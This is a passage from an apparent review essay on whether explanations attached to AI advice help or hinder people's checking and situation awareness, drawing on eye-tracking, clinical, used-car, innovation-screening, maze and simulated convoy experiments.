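The totals are almost identical, so on average the planners read the reasons in place of about 20 seconds of looking at the plan. But individual times varied widely (the standard deviation for the plan was 82 seconds without reasons and 67 with them), and the researchers found no reliable change in the number of seconds. The 20-second drop could therefore be chance, and the shift in shares is the firmer result.

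Rollwagen and colleagues counted how many suggestions people accepted in this task but didn't measure whether they were right to accept them, so the effect of the reasons on accuracy is unknown. People accepted 4.44 out of six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them. Confidence and reported trust barely differed either.

### A loss or a saving?

In their results, the researchers suggested that explanations had reduced the need to check the plan by eye. In their discussion, they argued that users had relied on the explanations for reassurance instead of checking independently. The eye-movement data fit both interpretations, but a designer would welcome the first and worry about the second.

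Giving a reason for a suggestion could make checking it more efficient. A planner who sees only that a nurse should have Saturday off must search the plan to work out why. If she also sees "reduction of overstaffing", she can go straight to the row that counts the staff on each shift. But that reason covers only the main benefit of the change. If she stops there, she could miss a drawback elsewhere in the plan, such as a shift that now has too few experienced nurses.

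Rollwagen and colleagues cited the unchanged acceptance rate as a sign of shallow engagement. This is weak evidence, because planners would also have made about as many changes as before if the reasons had harmlessly saved them some searching. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to plant some bad suggestions. The reduced searching would be harmless if planners rejected as many of these with reasons as without, and harmful if they rejected fewer.

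AI support may help users search less of an image and focus on the relevant parts. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the lesions and made more accurate diagnoses.

AI support doesn't always take attention from the task. In a pilot study by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Both studies compared AI support with none, so their results can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself.

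### The Minecraft experiments: watching and building

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the block-building video game Minecraft. Unlike a shift plan, the game keeps changing while the person reads. A human player and an AI teammate worked together on a house of 89 pieces. The AI could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the human could build.

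The top half of the screen showed two live views of the game, one for each teammate. Explanations appeared in panels underneath, so reading them meant looking away from those views. The simpler explanation was a short status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The fuller one was a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions that led the AI teammate to each action, with the current path highlighted.

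In one experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game without playing. Each saw about ten minutes with no explanation, ten with status phrases and ten with decision trees, in random order. Every two minutes the researchers stopped the recording for a freeze test with three questions on each level of situation awareness:

| Level | Example of a question | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
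| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant change |
| Comprehension | Does the AI teammate take the wood in the chest into account? | Higher with the phrase, and higher still with the tree |
| Projection | What will the AI teammate do next? | Higher with the tree than with no explanation |

These gains are real, but "comprehension" here means knowing the AI teammate's rules. The driver's equivalent would be knowing how her app chooses routes, which is different from realising that a queue is forming ahead. The decision tree also displayed the answers to many of these questions, so viewers only had to read and remember them.

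Paleja and colleagues concluded from the perception scores that the two live views were enough for people to follow what was happening. The scores also don't suggest that reading the panels made viewers miss anything. However, the viewers only had to watch, so they had attention to spare. There might also have been a small loss that doesn't show in the average. One perception question was about what the AI teammate was doing at that moment, and viewers could read the answer in the status phrase. Better answers to that question could have offset worse ones about the wood or the house, and the researchers reported scores only by level.

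In the other experiment, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours had to build the house as quickly as they could. They first built it alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed the 17 faster players as experts and the 13 slower ones as novices. Each player then built the house three more times with the AI teammate, once with each type of explanation and once with none.

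Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the decision tree or no explanation. The decision tree did not make them significantly faster than having no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues plotted build times relative to the version without explanations and gave no figures in minutes, so it is hard to tell whether the experts lost a few seconds or a large part of their lead.

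The researchers hypothesized that the experts lost more by attending to the explanations than they gained. Reading an explanation takes time, which is worthwhile only if the explanation helps the player coordinate with her teammate. The AI teammate was designed to be helpful, so an expert could probably already guess what it would do. A novice had more to learn and could learn it quickly from a three-word phrase. The tree contained more information but took longer to read.

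Half of the players could also see the AI teammate's guess about what they themselves were doing. The experts in this half had more to read and took longer to build the house than the other experts, as the hypothesis predicts. But this comparison splits 17 people into two groups, and the researchers divided players into experts and novices only after noticing the two clusters.

Other evidence fits less well. Players reported about the same workload with and without explanations, which is awkward for any claim that the panels overloaded them, although a distraction can waste time without feeling like work. The experts may also have lost time by experimenting. The tree showed which of their own actions would make the AI teammate fetch stone or chop wood, and a curious player might have tried to steer it. Nobody tracked the players' eyes, so the experiment can't distinguish time spent reading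 from time spent steering. (An eye-tracking analysis of a simulated convoy mission comes up later, with the question of how much reasoning to show.)

Paleja and colleagues gave the freeze test only to the people who watched, because they didn't want to interrupt the people who were building. The builders may have learned less from the panels than the viewers did, since they also had to work on the house. The two experiments together therefore don't show that explanations made experts more aware but slower.

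Players couldn't easily judge how much the explanation distracted them from the task. They rated the AI teammate as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with a decision tree than when it had no explanation, though the tree made neither group faster.

### Explanations that send users back to the evidence

In two recent studies, clinicians looked more when they had explanations. In the clearer study, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with advice from an AI, which was right about 18 of them. Half of the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray to inspect and a feature to look for there. The card contained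 no diagnosis or confidence score.

When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked at the X-ray for an average of 5.12 seconds, compared with 4.26 seconds for those without it. They also switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often, 8.52 times compared with 6.04. The share of time they spent on the X-ray did not change, so they took longer over each case. The extra reading didn't reduce the time they spent looking at the X-ray because the image stayed in front of them and they could take longer, which a driver or an air traffic controller often can't do.

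It is less certain whether the extra looking helped. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, while participants without it rejected 51.2%, and Han and colleagues didn't treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with a card showing them where to look, participants followed the AI in more than four out of ten cases where it was wrong.

Accuracy did improve in the other study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed images of skin lesions with only an AI's diagnosis to help them, then diagnosed the same images again with text and highlighted regions that explained the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

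They also made more fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. When they agreed with the AI, the average rose from 14.2 to 16.7 per case, and when they disagreed it rose from 19.6 to 22.7. Some of the extra fixations may have been on the explanations rather than the lesions. The explained version always came second, so familiarity with the images or the task could account for part of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues thought this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

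These results are compatible with the nurse-scheduling study. Han's card gave participants something to look for in the X-ray, and some of the dermatologists' explanations were marks on the lesion itself, but the planners read a reason they could accept without going back to the plan. What an explanation directs people to do probably matters as much as how long it takes to read.

### What eye movements can show about awareness

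An eye tracker records where people looked, which is mainly useful for working out what they didn't see. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* notes that people searching an X-ray for small, faint targets have to look directly at one to find it. If a radiologist never looked at a small, faint nodule, she almost certainly didn't see it. The inference is weaker for a driver who never looked at a lorry braking in the next lane, because she could have noticed it from the corner of her eye.

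People can also look straight at something without recognising it. Radiologists can do this with abnormalities, and they tend to look longer at the ones they miss than at the ones they correctly find. A long look can therefore mean careful checking or confusion. Han and colleagues similarly note that their participants' gaze switches could reflect uncertainty as well as checking.

People may also check an AI's advice without looking back at the data. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 19 of them. The doctors examined a patient and chose drug doses before they saw an AI's recommendation with explanations. They fixated on the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe (960 against 700 fixations on average),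 but they looked no more at its explanations and not significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor.

The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and only 29% of the safe ones. The researchers saw no outward sign that anyone was trying to work out what was wrong with the advice, and from the eye-tracking data alone, the doctors might have seemed complacent. But they had read the chart and settled on a dose a few minutes earlier, so they could compare the recommendation with what they remembered.

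A freeze test can fill part of this gap, because it measures what a person knows regardless of when she looked. In the nurse-scheduling study, the researchers could have blanked the screen after a decision and asked which shifts were still short of staff. If planners who had read the reasons answered as well as those who hadn't, looking less at the plan would not have reduced what they knew about it.

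## How a stated reason can take the place of checking

The planners in the nurse-scheduling study spent a smaller share of their time on the shift plan when each suggestion came with a reason. This may be because a user reads the explanation, finds it convincing and decides she needn't look further. Or she might barely read it and take its presence as a sign that the advisor is competent. For example, a driver whose app suggests a detour because of an accident might think about the accident and conclude that the detour makes sense, or she might just notice that the app has given a reason, as it always does, and take the exit.

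If drivers accept advice because the content of its explanation persuades them, a weak reason might alert them to bad advice, and better content might help them catch errors. Better content will make no difference if drivers only notice that a reason is there. Most experiments can't tell designers which is happening, because they compare advice that has an explanation with advice that has none, and either effect could raise acceptance.

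### The early experiments

By the early 2020s, several experiments suggested that explanations may not help people catch an AI's mistakes, contrary to what researchers had hoped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Vered and colleagues reported that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

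Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people weren't thinking about the explanations they saw. In their experiment with 199 people, designs that compelled people to engage with the AI's reasons, for instance by making them decide first, led to significantly less overreliance than ordinary explanations did. If people had already been weighing the reasons carefully, these designs should have made much less difference.

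The type of explanation mattered too. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared feature-based explanations, which mark the parts of a case that most influenced the AI, with example-based explanations, which show similar cases. The feature-based explanations led people to accept wrong answers and did not improve their decisions compared with having no AI support. The example-based explanations reduced overreliance, and people who used them did better than either the AI or people working alone.

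One possible reason is that an example gives the user something to compare with the current case. If an app suggests a detour and highlights "accident reported", the driver learns what the advice is based on, but seeing that the same detour took 40 minutes last Friday helps her judge whether the advice is good.

### Do people read the explanations?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants looked at data such as grades and debts, made a first prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Depending on the group,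 the AI gave no explanation, highlighted the most influential entries in the student's data, or presented the same kind of information as a bar chart or text.

In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an attention test in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the wrong option, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire, 87% missed the hidden one.

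That figure is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers themselves judged that the test had been "too well hidden". They had put it in the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone who saw it had already chosen correctly, and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on.

A rough calculation shows that participants had less to gain from reading when the AI agreed with them. Across all cases, their first choices were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, both would be right in 48.0% of cases (0.655 × 0.733) and both wrong in 9.2% (0.345 × 0.267). The AI would then be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed (9.2 / 57.2) and, by the same method, about 41% of the cases where they disagreed. The 16% is probably too low, because a misleading case can fool both a person and an AI, but the gap is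 large enough to make checking much more worthwhile after a disagreement.

This roughly matches how participants behaved. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. In 44.8% of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. But quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, probably because people decide easy cases quickly.

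The 87% result therefore shows that people often skip an explanation of something they already believe. It doesn't show that they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, since most of them would presumably have made the same choice without one.

The cases in which the AI disagreed with participants are more informative, because they had to decide whether to change their minds. Participants switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference.

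The format shouldn't have mattered this much if participants had weighed only the content, but they also spent longer on the texts and charts, so they may have taken in more of them. The groups with texts and charts took part in a later round with a different AI, which could account for some of the difference. The estimates are also imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for texts runs from about 2 to 22 times).

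Texts were especially convincing to participants with no prior experience of AI. These participants switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues didn't statistically test the differences between these groups, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect if the texts persuaded people without leading them to check the advice.

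### Confidence in what a language model writes

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how closely it reflects the way the model reached its answer). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unfounded confidence.

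Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. They measured this with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by how confident people were in them, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

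Suppose people are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are correct, and 60% confident in 40 others, of which 50% are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the average calibration error is 16 points (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10). A perfectly calibrated person would score zero.

When people read the models' standard explanations, their confidence in the answers matched the answers' actual accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence scores did. The scores therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people couldn't get it from the explanations. On multiple-choice questions, most of people's calibration error was overconfidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

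The effect of length fits the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, because a reader can see that an explanation is long without following it. It would also fit the idea that explanations persuade people, if the longer ones contained more arguments. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in the answers, so their results don't show how many people would have checked an answer if they could.

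### The used-car experiment

Mishra and colleagues measured how people used a language model's advice. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a recommendation from the model, which was right 75% of the time. For half of the participants, the model also wrote a short explanation.

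The researchers varied something else as well. The model had assessed each car once from the photographs alone and once from the specifications alone, and half of the participants could see those two verdicts beside the overall recommendation. The two additions had similar effects:

| Addition to the recommendation | Followed correct advice, without and with it | Overrode wrong advice, without and with it |
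|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9% and 74.6% | 40.0% and 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | 69.8% and 74.7% | 41.9% and 35.8% |

In a study by Mishra and colleagues, explanations significantly increased adherence to correct advice. With explanations, people also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval is compatible with the rate of overriding falling from 40% to roughly 32% or rising to about 44%. Explanations did not raise adherence significantly more when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, so the study doesn't show that they helped people tell the two apart.

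Participants still made better decisions with explanations, because the model was right more often than they were. In every 100 decisions, explanations led them to accept about 3.5 more correct recommendations (4.7% of 75) and 0.6 more wrong ones (2.3% of 25). They would have done even better by accepting every recommendation, since 75% were correct and no group got more than 66.9% of its decisions right.

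With these figures, explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about six times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That is unlikely for a used car but quite possible for a drug dose.

The separate verdicts are better evidence that people can take a feature of the display as a sign of competence. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed, which made agreement useless for judging whether the advice was correct. Yet when the verdicts agreed, showing them made participants follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

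It was a mistake to take comfort from the matching verdicts, because both came from the same model, which can make the same error twice. A driver would make a similar mistake if she felt surer of a route because two apps that used the same traffic data recommended it. But participants couldn't have known that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and outside it two matching assessments are often a good sign.

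Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, which found that "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no useful content, can increase trust too. Since their content can't persuade anyone, the increase probably comes largely from users taking the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. However, trust reported on a questionnaire may not predict what people do.

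### Screening innovations with AI-written rationales

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), the innovations were entries to a global health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

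Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice it recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions. The increase in compliance depended on how persuasive the rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. This is evidence that the rationales persuaded evaluators, since they must have read at least some of the text to respond to its persuasiveness.

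The effect on decision quality is less settled. In the 2025 version, evaluators in both AI groups made better decisions than those without AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes what seems to be a later version, in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected substantially more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers explained that rationales suppress justified disagreement by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

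But the rationales may not have made people generally more deferential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI both with and without rationales, compared with 54% among evaluators who hadn't seen its recommendations. If rationales increased agreement with rejections but left overall agreement about the same, they must have reduced agreement with recommendations to advance an idea. Evaluators who had stopped checking would have accepted more of both kinds of recommendation.

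Perhaps a written case against an idea is more convincing than one for it. A new venture has many weaknesses for a model to list, and an evaluator who rejects it doesn't have to defend spending money on it. Whatever the reason, a designer who looked only at total agreement would have missed the effect.

Results in medicine also vary. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations could sometimes do more harm than good. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment became more accurate with explanations, possibly because specialists can better check a reason against what they see.

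### When an explanation is worth checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes the AI's errors easier to find. This extends the rule that a check is worthwhile when the effort it takes is less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

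Suppose that *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one, as before. Let *t* be the cost of doing the task oneself, *e* the cost of checking the explanation, and *d* the share of errors that the explanation reveals. Assume that a user who does the task herself always gets it right. She then has three options:

| What the user does | Expected loss |
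|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation unchecked | *p* × *L* |
| Does the task herself | *t* |
| Checks the explanation | *e* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* |

If *p* is 5% and *L* is 100, accepting the advice unchecked has an expected loss of 5. Suppose the task is hard, so *t* is 8. Without an explanation, she does best to accept all the advice. If checking an explanation adds 1 to her loss but reveals 90% of errors, her expected loss falls to 1.5 (1 + 0.1 × 5), so she should check it, and overreliance falls by 90%. If checking the same explanation added 7, her expected loss would be 7.5 and she would do better to ignore it.

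An explanation is also no help if the task is very easy. With *t* at 1, she should simply do it herself.

By the same arithmetic, an explanation can increase overreliance. Suppose *t* is 4, so that without an explanation she would do the task herself and catch every error. The advisor then adds a fluent explanation, and reading it adds 1 to her loss. She believes that reading it would expose 90% of errors, but it exposes only 10%. She expects a loss of 1.5, so she reads the explanation instead of doing the task and believes she has checked the advice. Her actual expected loss is 5.5 (1 + 0.9 × 5), which is worse than the loss of 5 she would expect if she accepted the advice without reading anything.

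This account of how persuasion replaces checking is plausible, and it doesn't require the user to be lazy. Her mistake is overestimating how much a reason can tell her. A user who treats the explanation as a sign of competence makes a different mistake by lowering her estimate of *p* without reading anything.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. One of their studies varied how easily people could spot the AI's mistakes from its explanation. On the hard mazes, 16 new participants saw an incomplete explanation and 15 saw one that made mistakes very obvious. The researchers compared them with groups of 85 from their earlier studies, who had seen no explanation, a highlighted one or a written one. The more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people over-relied on it.

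The new groups were small, and the researchers called this study exploratory. But they also found that people did not over-rely on the AI when they knew it was wrong. This suggests that participants in the other groups accepted bad advice because they hadn't noticed the error. If they had been deferring to the AI, making the error obvious would have helped less.

The account can also explain why explanations failed in some earlier experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which people could check an AI's summary by reading the passage themselves or by examining its explanation. Vasconcelos considered the two equally hard, so she was not surprised that people accepted the summary. In the used-car experiment, the explanation was short and easy to read, so *e* was low. But as Mishra and colleagues point out, it contained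 no new evidence about the car, so *d* was also low.

Effort may not be the only thing that keeps people from checking an AI's reasons. In an experiment by Alex Chan, described in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. Chan found that people avoid examining an AI's reasons when it makes them morally uncomfortable. A loan officer might not want to learn why the AI rated an applicant as risky, even if she could find out in a second.

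### Access to the evidence

If an explanation is useful mainly when it helps people verify the advice, showing them the evidence might work better. In a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, people over-relied less on a language model when its answers listed sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. Spillner and colleagues report that when they use language models themselves, they often notice that a source is given without paying much attention to what it says.

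Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach by putting two documents one click away, on the same screen. They asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could either use the verdict or choose to do more research.

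| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But both groups with written explanations were significantly less likely to open all of the evidence.

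Unlike in the nurse-scheduling study, the researchers here knew which advice was wrong, so they could test whether explanations led people to accept more of it. Explanations replaced some checking, but people who saw them didn't accept detectably more wrong verdicts. The explanations often quoted or summarised the evidence, so a participant could sometimes judge the verdict from the explanation and a single document. Some said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic that way. However, a moderate increase in overreliance could have gone undetected, because each group had about 70 people and each person saw only four wrong verdicts.

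Warren and colleagues concluded that access to the evidence let people judge the AI whichever explanation they saw. That may be right, but everyone in the experiment had that access, so the researchers couldn't test whether it made the difference.

How much participants attended to the evidence also depended on what the researchers asked them to decide. In pilot sessions, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked instead whether participants would use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. A designer who wants users to look at the case could presumably do the opposite and ask them about the case itself.

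People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (*r* = −0.29) and the explanations more (*r* = 0.26). This fits the idea that an explanation replaces checking mainly for people who already trust the advisor. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants might have come to trust the AI because they found its explanations accurate.

### Accepting advice and knowing the task

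None of these experiments measured situation awareness. The early experiments, the used-car experiment, the innovation study and the maze studies measured whether people accepted the AI's advice and, in most cases, whether they were right to. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence. Spillner and colleagues also recorded how long people took, and Warren and colleagues recorded which documents people opened, but a person can open a document without remembering anything in it.

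Users' acceptance of advice may not reflect their awareness of the situation. A used-car buyer might study every photograph and still accept wrong advice because the explanation persuaded her. Another might reject the advice out of general suspicion without having noticed the mileage. To distinguish these cases, Mishra and colleagues could have hidden the listing after some decisions and asked about the car's mileage or visible damage.

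Persuasion and signs of competence should both make people follow an advisor more. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, the chart did not significantly increase adherence among the confident players whose awareness fell, which limits what the experiments can explain about that game.

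## How much of its reasoning an advisor shows

Most of the experiments so far compared advice with a reason to advice without one. A designer who gives reasons must also decide how much to show. A navigation app could display only the new route. It could add that there is an accident ahead, and also when the accident report came in or how certain the new arrival time is.

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory predicts that users' situation awareness improves as a system discloses more information. But when researchers from the same laboratory tested this with a simulated convoy, giving a short reason helped people reject bad advice, and adding one more detail removed most of that benefit. Awareness followed a different pattern from errors, so it is harder to treat low awareness as a sign of complacency.

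### The transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, matched what an automated system shows to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| What the system shows | Example from a navigation app | What it should help the user do |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims, current state and plan | "To the airport by the side road" | Perceive what the system is doing |
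| Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | "Accident two miles ahead" | Comprehend why it is doing it |
| The outcome it expects, with any uncertainty | "Arrival at 3:10, give or take 15 minutes" | Project what will happen next |

Unlike Endsley's levels, the three kinds of disclosure are independent. An app can show an arrival time without giving any reason for the route.

The model predicts greater awareness partly because a user who can see the system's reasoning doesn't have to work it out. She is also more likely to stay involved. If she can't see why a navigation app chose a route, she has little to contribute to the decision and may stop paying attention to it. But if she sees that the app is avoiding a side road because of a flood warning, and she knows the warning ended this morning, she can correct the app.

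However, the model is mainly about awareness of the system, which overlaps with awareness of the road only when the app's reasons concern things the driver needs to know anyway. If an explanation mentions an accident, she learns about the accident but not about the lorry beside her.

### The convoy task

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) report two experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, each with 60 people recruited through a university and about 21 years old on average. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles moving through a simulated town: their own, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or a roadside bomb, an AI agent called RoboLeader recommended a different route, which the participant could accept or reject. RoboLeader made six recommendations in each of three half-hour missions, and 12 of the 18 were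 right.

To tell RoboLeader's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, participants had to combine map icons, which marked possible hazards, with text messages in which a commander reported whether each hazard was real or had cleared. If fog on the original route had cleared, for example, that route was safe and RoboLeader's recommendation was wrong. Participants also had to watch camera views for threats and answer the commander's questions. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units.

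Each participant used one of three versions of RoboLeader. These are typical messages from the first experiment:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| No reason | "Change to convoy path recommended" |
| Reason | The same, plus "Activity in area: Dense Fog" |
| Reason and time | The same as the reason version, plus "TOR: 1 [h]" |

"TOR" stands for time of report, so in this example RoboLeader had received the information an hour earlier. The researchers added the time to make participants think about the quality of the information, but didn't tell them how to use it.

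All of this falls within the second level of the model. Even the fullest version didn't show the expected outcome or RoboLeader's uncertainty, so the experiments varied only the amount of reasoning shown and didn't test the whole model.

The simulation paused after a participant acknowledged a recommendation and resumed when she had decided, so she could take her time reading without missing much on the road. Reading time is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the groups.

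### Experiment 1: a reason helped, and adding the time did not

In the first experiment, participants saw possible hazards on their current route but not on the alternative. Each version had 20 participants, and these were the average results:

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
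| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Reported trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

People who saw only a reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason (*p* = 0.001) or people who saw both a reason and the time (*p* = 0.016). Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations had seen no reasons.

The reason helped participants tell wrong recommendations from right ones. They rejected 81% of the wrong recommendations when given a reason, compared with 46% without one, while rejections of right recommendations rose only from 7% to 9%. Few of the explanations in the earlier experiments had this effect.

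It probably worked because the message showed participants what to check. Someone who read "Dense Fog" could look for what the commander said about fog, much as the card in the X-ray study showed clinicians which region to inspect. The answer was on the same screen, and finding it took no special skill.

The evidence on overall performance is weaker. The improvement from 14.10 to 15.70 correct decisions was borderline (*p* = 0.053), and the fall to 14.70 was not significant. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) nevertheless stated in the abstract of an earlier paper on this experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, that performance decreased when participants saw more of the reasoning.

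The group that made the best decisions reported the least trust in the agent, although the difference was significant only in comparison with the reason-and-time group. The researchers had expected a reason to raise trust, but it may have made people more critical of the agent, which was appropriate because the agent was wrong a third of the time.

The researchers counted wrong acceptances as complacent behaviour. These are certainly overreliance, but calling them complacency is harder to justify. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so accepting a wrong recommendation led to an unnecessary detour but no extra danger. That made checking less worthwhile than an error rate of one in three would suggest, and a participant who hadn't worked out whether the fog had cleared could sensibly take the detour. All three groups were in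 this position, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Awareness followed a different pattern

The researchers measured awareness by having the commander ask 18 questions in each mission, six for each of Endsley's levels. Unlike in a freeze test, the simulation's display stayed on, although many of the questions were about things the convoy had already passed. Higher scores are better:

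| Level | Typical question | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many dump trucks have you passed? | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension | Why are you on your current route? | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection | How safe will your current route be? | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |

The group with the highest situation awareness accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as the group with the lowest, which was the best at rejecting bad advice. If low awareness were a reliable symptom of complacency, as Schaffer suggested after the Diner's Dilemma experiment, the least aware group should have accepted more wrong recommendations than the others.

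Wright and colleagues thought the reason-and-time group had high perception scores because these participants neglected the route decisions and so had more attention for their surroundings. This is possible, since keeping up with the commander's messages meant looking away from the cameras.

But people with spare attention should also have spotted more threats, and the three groups detected nearly the same number, with averages of 44.45, 45.05 and 44.75. Both tasks used the same camera views, so it would be strange for a trade-off to help people count dump trucks without helping them find threats.

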